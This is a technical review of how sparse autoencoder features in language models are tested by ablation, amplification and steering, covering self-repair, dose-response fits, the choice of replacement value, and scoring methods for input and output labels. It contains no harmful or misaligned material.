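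The choice of method affects which features a researcher would pick. When ablated on new prompts, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability by an average of 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations, depending on the model, while sets chosen by regression coefficient changed it by less than 0.03. For steering, the advantage of gradients shrank as the push grew, because a gradient measured at the natural state is a poor guide to a feature's effect far from it. The gradient picked the candidate with the largest response per unit of push in 16 of 28 comparisons with a push of one maximum activation, but in only 5 with a push of five maximum activations, where random choice would be right about 3 times.

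### Doubling a feature and removing it

Doubling an active feature shifts the state by $+a$, and removing it shifts the state by $-a$, so the two interventions can be compared on the same text with the same amount of change. This tests asymmetry better than steering in one set of texts and ablating in another. Jack Lindsey ran this comparison for a short note in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. Lindsey trained an SAE on the third layer of a four-layer transformer, sampled texts where each feature was active, multiplied its activation by 0 or 2, and measured how much the model's next-token cross-entropy loss increased.

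Giglemiani and colleagues report that removing a feature harmed the model significantly more than doubling it. Damping the feature affected the output almost as much as removing it. A neuron that saturates and has a threshold just below the feature's usual activation would produce both findings. Damping the feature would switch the neuron off, so removing the feature entirely would add little, while doubling it would leave the neuron on.

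But removal can do greater harm even without thresholds or saturation. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and a feature gives the correct one a logit advantage of 2. The feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its strength.

| Feature | Logit advantage | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unchanged | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
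| Doubled | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Removing the feature raises the loss by 0.57, and doubling it lowers the loss by 0.11. When a feature supports the right answer, removing it raises the loss more than doubling it lowers the loss. The pattern reverses for features that support a wrong answer, but a trained model's active features presumably help more often than they hurt. To distinguish this explanation from saturation, a researcher would have to record changes in logits as well as loss. The evidence comes from a very small model, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

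### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a removed part did, because later parts of the model may partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the story. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copied the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, began to contribute the name instead.

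In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed something similar, which they called the Hydra effect, when they removed whole layers of a larger model. They also found that late feedforward layers often cancel part of what earlier layers wrote. McDougall and colleagues traced part of the backup behaviour to *copy suppression*, in which an attention head lowers the score of a token that the model is already predicting. If a researcher removes the heads that promote the token, the suppression weakens because there is less of a prediction to suppress.

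Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in several families of models and on ordinary text. They compared how much removing an attention head changed the correct token's logit with how much it changed the head's own direct contribution to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

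One cause is layer normalization. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization factors before and after ablation, and no other later part reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. Normalization then scales the remaining 14.5 up to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

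Another cause is called *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In most cases of self-repair, a small number of neurons produced a significant share of the effect, but the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

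Whether self-repair makes amplification and ablation disagree depends on whether later parts of the model always respond in proportion to a head's output or respond only to its loss. Suppose the head adds 1 to the logit and the later neuron always subtracts 0.7 for every unit the head adds. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.3 and doubling its output raises the logit by 0.3, so both experiments understate the head's direct contribution equally. Normalization behaves similarly, because a push that lengthens the residual vector scales down the rest. But if a backup head adds 0.7 only when the original head is missing, removing the original lowers the logit by 0.3, while doubling its output raises the logit by the full 1.

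### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts always respond in proportion. Removing a part tests only one value of it, which cannot distinguish a proportional response from a backup that switches on, so they changed the part gradually. They studied single neurons and other directions read from the model's weights, not SAE features.

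Ahmad and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model classified factual statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the model's answer.

They measure a core neuron on a scale set by its values on the two partner statements. If its activation is $a(x)$ on the statement in question and $a(x')$ on the partner, the midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then corresponds to a *dose* of

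$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its natural value, −1 when it takes its value from the paired statement, and 0 when it is at the midpoint of the two and no longer distinguishes the statements. Doses from −1 to +1 keep the neuron between its two natural values.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of many later directions. They held the core at the chosen dose, replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. (The partner run used a mirror-image dose, so that the core was as far from the midpoint on the opposite side.) They propose that the contribution of a later direction $r$ follows a straight line:

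$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ describes how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against the core. One neuron in Gemma lowered the verdict's lead by 2.1 in the unmodified model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal, this effect shrank to zero and then reversed, until the neuron raised the lead by 3.9.

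Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. A reliable slope shows only that a direction responds to the core, though Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law. They give better evidence for a straight line by fitting lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and using them to predict the results at ±½. The typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well.

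Below −1, the response saturated, so the straight line describes the natural range. An ablation that lands far outside that range will produce less compensation per unit of dose. If the dose varies between prompts without the researcher noticing, a regular response can look noisy. Ahmad and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies found no simple rule. They also tested the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

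This is good evidence that much apparent repair in these tasks comes from opposition that existed before the ablation. It doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold more widely, because nearly all the results come from one kind of question and a single answer token, and because Ahmad and colleagues chose later directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated.

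The dose also never went above +1, so the experiment doesn't directly test amplification. If the line continued above +1, counterweights would weaken amplification as much as they weaken ablation. If they saturate above the natural range as they do below it, strong amplification would overcome them and make the feature look more powerful than ablation does.

### Choosing the value that replaces a feature

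*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports one argument for swapping in a value from another input instead of using zero or an average, which can take a model too far from states it could actually reach. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance, and report that using it identifies the components behind factual recall better than earlier methods do.

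The dose scale shows how much these choices can differ. In the example below, a neuron's activation averages 4 over the dataset and is 8 on the input that supplies the swapped value.

| Value on the text | Value on its partner | Dose from zero | Dose from the average | Dose from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 5 | −11 | −3 | +5 |

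For the pair with values of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero more than reverses its signal on one text and strengthens it on the other. An experimenter who called both changes "removal" would average an inversion with an amplification. When the two natural values are close together, as with 6 and 5, even mean-ablation gives a large dose, because the scale divides by a small contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean-ablation was neutral on average across their true statements, but not for each pair.

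When an SAE feature is active on one text and inactive on its partner, with values of 8 and 0 for example, setting it to zero gives it the partner's value. Zero-ablation is then the same intervention as swapping in the partner's value. This supports the usual choice of zero for SAE features, but only when the feature is inactive on the comparison text. If a feature is strongly active on both texts and its values differ only slightly, zero is far outside the range that distinguishes them.

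The replacement value used in ablation can change which part of a model seems responsible for a feature. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post, describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds when a sequence repeats. The author ablated the attention heads in one layer one at a time to find which one drives the feature. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation pointed to different heads, though this was a small test of a single feature.

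For attention heads, zero-ablation also tends to change the length of the residual vector more than other kinds of ablation do. Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output in Pythia-160M at the tokens where it contributed most. Normalization scaled up the rest of the residual vector on 91 percent of these tokens when the replacement was another output, on 99 percent when it was the average, and on all of them when it was zero. For another head, zero-ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation for heads or holding the normalization factor fixed.

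### When removal is off-distribution

Ablating a feature can put the model in an unusual state even though zero is a normal value for almost every SAE feature. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates features for bridges, San Francisco and landmarks together. If only the bridge feature is removed, the others still indicate the bridge. Ordinary text may never produce that combination, in which case later layers were not trained on it. The model might then recover the missing concept from the other features, which would look like self-repair, or respond in a way that has little to do with the feature's usual role.

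Removing a feature is more natural when some real text would produce nearly the same state without it. Pairs of statements that differ in one fact come close to meeting this condition, because the other statement in the pair shows what the feature's value would be if only that fact changed. Even a swapped value can conflict with the text that receives it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, so the two texts should differ only in a controlled way. Steering a feature below zero, as in the joint "suppression" of three features in Qwen, is a different intervention from removing it.

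Amplifying and ablating a feature in the same texts avoids the problem of averaging over different contexts. For a feature with activation $a$, a researcher can shift the state by $-a$, $-a/2$, $+a/2$ and $+a$ and record the change in the relevant logits. If opposite shifts of the same size produce equal and opposite changes, this suggests the effect is stable over that range. A response that flattens above the natural activation suggests saturation, and one that drops sharply just below it suggests a threshold. Adding the same amounts in texts where the feature is inactive then shows whether it needs other features to have an effect, especially if the features it probably depends on are active in only some of those texts.

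If removing a feature has no effect, another feature may be substituting for it, and the researcher can check by removing the feature together with other candidates. If removing A or B alone has no effect but removing both does, the features follow the pattern of an OR neuron, and it would be wrong to conclude from the separate ablations that neither matters. But removing several features also moves the model's internal state further from the states that ordinary text produces, so the comparison needs control groups of other features with similar activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing whether a behaviour returns when its proposed cause is restored, whether it disappears when the cause is removed, and whether both results hold on new examples.

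## Why output labels are harder to validate than input labels

Researchers can check an input label against the feature's activation, which the SAE computes for any text. To check an output label, they have to intervene on the feature and measure the effect. That effect depends on how they intervene, so two careful tests of the same label can support opposite conclusions.

### Checking an input label

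Paulo and colleagues run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. A language model reads 40 of the active passages and writes a label. To score the label, the researchers take 100 passages where the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it is inactive. In a test called *detection*, another language model sees the label and a passage, but not the activations, and judges whether the feature is active there. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some words are marked, and the language model judges whether those words activate the feature. The researchers check each answer against the recorded activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

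A few new texts can be enough to show that an input label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. One label described web development instructions, but texts written to match it did not activate the feature. The other label was third-person singular verbs, and texts written to match it also failed to activate its feature. That feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

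Testing input labels also involves choices, and different tests can give different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which that word activates the feature. But both scores measured how well the label described the same recorded activations, which anyone with the same model, SAE and text can reproduce.

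### Checking an output label

To test whether a feature promotes "legal language", a researcher has to make at least seven choices before generating any steered output to compare with the label.

- **Operation:** Adding a constant raises the feature everywhere, while a clamp can raise it in one text and lower it in another.
- **Strength:** A weak push may leave the state on its plateau, and a very strong one produces gibberish.
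- **Position:** A strength that works on the generated tokens can ruin the text when applied to the whole prompt.
- **Contexts:** The feature may need other features that are active in only some texts.
- **Length of text:** A small rise in a legal term's chance per token may go unnoticed in 8 tokens but be obvious in 100.
- **Measure:** A word's logit can rise a lot while the word remains too improbable to appear.
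- **Judge:** Two people or language models may disagree about whether a text counts as legal language.

With three options for each choice, there are already 2,187 possible tests of the same label.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) illustrates these choices. It tested whether SHAP, a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among its inputs, finds SAE features that affect the output. The researchers set one strength multiplier for all features by trying four values on three highly ranked features. They chose the smallest value that changed the output probability by at least 2 percentage points on average while pushing fewer than a quarter of the outputs close to 0 or 1. SHAP had scored features only at the last token, so they tested steering at that token alone as well as at every token. These precautions are sensible, but a feature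 that needs a larger multiplier than those three would still appear to have no effect.

*SAEScientist-Bench* gives an example of features that pass an input test but fail an output test. AI agents searched for a feature that represents Portuguese. Three agents found one that switched the model's answers into fluent Portuguese. Four others submitted features whose activations were correlated with Portuguese, but steering with them produced no Portuguese in response to any of six instructions. *SAEScientist-Bench* concludes that these features have no causal influence on the generated text. This is stronger than the evidence supports, because six failures at the tested settings do not rule out an effect at other strengths or positions.

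### What natural text leaves open

Guo and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour on ordinary text does not, in general, determine the effect of steering the feature. If it did, researchers could avoid many of these choices.

Let $F(x)$ be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, when its internal state is $x$. Let $V$ be the space spanned by all the differences between natural states, meaning states that the model reaches on the observed texts. Now choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and a natural state $x_1$, and define a second possible response:

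$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

For any natural state, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two responses agree. If an intervention shifts the state by $\Delta$, the effects under the two responses differ by $\zeta^\top \Delta$. If the average shift is not in $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can make the average difference any number. The observed texts are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

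As a two-dimensional example, suppose features A and B always have equal activations in natural text, so natural states include (2, 2) and (5, 5) but never (3, 2). The table compares three models that share the same SAE and differ only in how they compute the output from the activations $a$ and $b$.

| Output | At (2, 2) | At (5, 5) | After raising A from (2, 2) to (3, 2) | Effect of raising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
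| $b$ | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ | 2 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| $4b - 3a$ | 2 | 5 | −1 | −3 |

The three models are indistinguishable on natural text. In each, the output rises by 1 whenever A's activation rises by 1, so A looks like a feature that promotes the output. But raising A alone has no effect in one model, raises the output as expected in another, and strongly lowers it in the third. Any input label for A is equally accurate in all three models, because it describes only when A is active.

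The proof applies only when the intervention moves the model's state outside the space that natural states span. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so the states in each group differed along at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering shift lay outside those dimensions. A larger sample of text would cover more dimensions, possibly all of them. Even then, a strong intervention could produce a state that no text produces, and two models that behave the same on every natural state can respond differently there.

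Observed associations also poorly predicted the effects of interventions in the four real models that Guo and colleagues tested, though training may be unlikely to produce alternatives as contrived as those in the proof. The proof limits what researchers can infer from observation alone, but anyone with access to the model can still learn a feature's output effects by running the intervention.

### Four scoring methods

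*Intervention scoring*, from Paulo and colleagues, measures whether steered text makes a label easier to guess. They take passages that activate the feature, cut each one off at the first token where it does, and let the model continue with and without steering. A separate language model then gives the probability of the label $z$ after reading each continuation. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

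If the label "fruit" has a probability of 0.001 after the ordinary text and 0.01 after the steered text, that pair contributes about 2.3 to the score. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one, and labels scored higher on their own features than on others. Fixing the KL divergence matters because very strong steering can force the same output every time, which makes almost any feature easy to label.

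Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a multiple-choice test, which they call *output-based evaluation*. They steer with the labelled feature and with two random features, producing twelve short texts for each. A language model judge picks the set of texts that matches the label. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly for 49 percent of input labels and 57 percent of labels based on the tokens that the decoder direction promotes directly. Chance is 33 percent. If the judge picks at random whenever it can't identify the right set, it identified the right set for only about 24 percent of features using input labels and 35 percent using the token-based labels.

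This test is lenient because the other two sets are about something else, so even a loosely accurate label can pass. Each set also mixes texts from positive and negative clamps, so a label can pass even if it describes what the feature suppresses instead of what it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are fairly noisy and that their method does not distinguish promotion from suppression.

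The *output score* in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, tracks only the highest-ranked of the twenty tokens that the decoder direction promotes most directly, and it does not test a written label. It can therefore find features that are useful for steering but miss a predictable effect on other words. For example, one feature activates on the word "primary", and its twenty tokens are variants of that word. Its output score was close to zero, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, whose top token was "contact", made the model write about "lenses". The label "promotes words that follow 'contact'" would have been more accurate than "promotes 'contact'".

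*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes an input label, an output label and an explanation of how they are connected. To score the output label, the agent steers the feature in contexts that naturally activate it, then collects the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A language model marks which tokens fit the label. The score is the share of the total logit rise that comes from tokens that fit the label, minus a penalty for tokens that fit the label but whose logits fall.

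For example, suppose steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "cat" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units of increase and scores 0.83. The label "adjectives for animals" covers the same increase but also includes "fierce", so it takes a penalty of 3/6 and scores 0.33. Liu and colleagues added this penalty because labels broad enough to fit almost anything scored well under an earlier version.

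The agent's labels scored 66.7 percent on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, while labels from TokenChange, which averages logit changes over random prompts, scored 27.8 percent. But the agent can revise both the label and the steering settings for up to ten rounds, and the reported score comes from the round it selects. On a set of 250 features, its average score rose from 32.5 percent before revision to 69.5 percent after. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the label to the test, and scoring the final labels on new prompts would show how much.

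| | Intervention scoring | Output-based evaluation | Output score | Dual-end agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it sets strength | Tunes each feature to a chosen KL divergence | Uses two positive and two negative clamps per feature, at KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 | Uses a factor of 10 for every feature | Lets the agent adjust strength for each feature |
| Contexts | 30 passages that activate the feature | Three open-ended prompts, such as "I think" | "In my experience," | Up to five prompts, usually ones that activate the feature |
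| Output examined | Up to 8 generated tokens | Up to 25 generated tokens per text | Probabilities of the next token | Changes in logits |
| Success | The label becomes more probable after steered text | The judge picks the right set out of three | One of twenty chosen tokens gains probability and rank | The score is at least 0.5 |
| Main result | Trained features beat random ones, and the scores have a slight negative correlation with fuzzing | 49% for input labels, 57% for projected tokens | Keeping features that score at least 0.9 raises matching words from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per text | 66.7%, against 27.8% for TokenChange |
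| Failures it would miss | Different effects where the feature is normally silent, or later in the text | Labels that are too broad or have the wrong sign | Effects on words outside the list, or only at lower strengths | Promoted words that the model would never write, and labels fitted to the test prompts |

None of the four methods tests whether the label holds across a range of strengths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use several clamps, but they give the judge all the resulting texts together.

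Two of these studies also compared input and output labels. Liu and colleagues found that the labels expressed the same concept for 29.3 percent of the 215 features where both had passed. For another 63.7 percent, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7 percent had no clear connection, such as a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the labels similar for 41 of 100 features. The two studies used different categories, but in both, most features needed separate input and output labels.

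### How the protocol changes the verdict

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports a two- to threefold improvement in SAE steering on *AxBench* after removing features with low output scores, but much of that improvement appeared before any filtering. The table gives the benchmark scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of a maximum of 2.

| Layer | SAE score reported by *AxBench* | New score without filtering | New score with filtering |
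|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the experiment without changing how features were selected. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge caused this. They also used a different judge model and a different rule for choosing each feature's strength. Filtering alone improved their own results by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

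Liu and colleagues tried the same filter in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, using *AxBench*'s procedure, and found no benefit. They also applied two rules for choosing strength to the same generated texts. The average score was 0.140 with the *AxBench* rule and 0.105 with the rule from Arad and colleagues. Part of this gap is expected, because the *AxBench* rule selects strengths using the same measure later used to grade them. Model size, judge, instructions and rule all differed between the two studies, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute their different result to any one of them.

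The choice of judge also affects individual verdicts. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, using the same evidence and scoring rules, the two models disagreed in 12.9 percent of cases about whether an output label passed.

### What the tests cost

Running a text once through the model and the SAE gives the activations of every feature. Neuronpedia's records for Gemma-2-2B come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Language models still have to score the labels, but that is fairly cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features by detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588.

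Steering tests need separate runs for each feature. Testing 32,000 features at 7 strengths on 20 prompts, with 100 generated tokens each, requires

$$32{,}000 \times 7 \times 20 \times 100 = 448{,}000{,}000$$

generated tokens. That is about 95 times as many tokens as in the Neuronpedia pass, and generating a token usually takes longer than reading one. The total covers only one operation and one choice of positions, and a judge would still have to assess 4.48 million texts.

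Some existing methods reduce computation by testing less. Output-based evaluation uses only three prompts and short texts, so it generates at most 300 tokens for the feature being tested, or 9.6 million for 32,000 features. The output score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or 53 hours for 32,000 features, but tests only one prompt and one strength. The agent from Liu and colleagues uses about 758,000 language-model tokens to produce three descriptions of each feature, or about 24 billion tokens for 32,000 features.

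For a small number of features, output tests can require fewer tokens than input tests. The full sweep above generates only 14,000 tokens for one feature, while finding that feature's natural activations might require a pass over millions. By token count alone, the sweep overtakes the Neuronpedia pass at about 337 features. The amount of computation is therefore a good reason not to test every feature in an SAE this way, but it hardly justifies skipping the one that a developer plans to use.

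With gradients, some output tests take almost as little compute as reading activations. Multiplying the gradient from one backward pass by each decoder direction estimates the local effects of all 32,000 features, so 20 prompts need only 20 backward passes. Researchers could use this to find features that raise the log-probability of a list of legal terms, but they have to choose the list first, so the search will not reveal unexpected effects on other words. The estimates also become unreliable for strong steering, so the best candidates still need a steering test at the intended strength.

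Duan's screening method in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* could also reduce the number of features to test. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly caused fewer changes in later features, relative to their effect on the logits. The benefit became less consistent when Duan switched to an SAE with four times as many features.

### Where input labels do worse

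Input labels are easier to check, but many are incomplete. A common mistake is to write the label from only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels describe weaker activations less accurately. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths had a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for labels based on the top examples. However, some of these broader labels were too vague to be useful.

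A label can also describe every example correctly and still fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters found 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83 percent for genuine ones. A feature that appears to detect watermelons may therefore miss many passages about them.

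The true rate of such failures could be higher. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when their example texts were shortened, leaving 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. They think this selection may have favoured simpler features.

For some features, especially in late layers, the output is easier to describe than the input. The feature that promotes words about reputation, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6. It is active where such a word is likely to come next. In both Gemma models that Arad and colleagues studied, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the final third showed the reverse. Both scores rely on the list of directly promoted tokens, which is less reliable in early layers, so the method may exaggerate the contrast.

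Output descriptions can help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected features of Gemma-2-2B that had no known activating text and wrote new prompts using the tokens linked to each feature's output. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream but only 9 percent of those in feedforward layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough.

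### Writing an output label that can fail

A researcher can make an output label testable by stating the conditions under which it should hold and the result that would count against it. "Legal language" does neither. For an invented feature in Gemma-2-2B, a checkable version could read:

> The tester adds the feature's decoder direction after layer 20 at every generated token, scaled to 10, 20 or 30 percent of the average residual vector's length, and generates 100-token answers to 100 everyday questions that do not mention the law. The share of answers containing at least one of 50 listed legal terms should rise with each increase in length and reach at least 40 percent. It should stay below 10 percent when the tester instead adds ten random directions or the directions of ten unrelated features, scaled to the same lengths. At least 90 percent of the steered answers should pass a stated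 test for repetition.

A full record would also identify the SAE and the feature's number, list the questions and legal terms, and give the settings used to generate the text. The researcher should decide all of these before the test and use other questions to choose the strengths. Otherwise, the label may fit only the examples it was based on.

Each condition rules out a different way for the label to look right by accident. The list of terms prevents someone from broadening the definition of "legal language" after reading the answers, and the comparison directions show whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Measuring three strengths and checking for repetition help distinguish a steady response from a sudden switch or a breakdown into repetitive text.

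A word list can miss legal writing that uses none of the listed terms. A judge model would recognise more of it, but the label would then have to name the judge and give its instructions. The researcher could check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ratings and a second judge's verdicts.

The new label is much narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover removing the feature, steering the prompt, or answering questions about contracts, each of which needs its own test. If the feature promotes legal terms only when the text already mentions a dispute, the label should include that condition. Some features may have effects too varied to describe in a short label.

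Testing this label takes 30,000 generated tokens for the feature and 600,000 for the twenty comparison directions. The researcher can reuse the comparison texts for other features at the same layer if the questions and strengths stay the same. To test a second label with a different word list, they would only need to steer the new feature and count the new words in the existing comparison texts.
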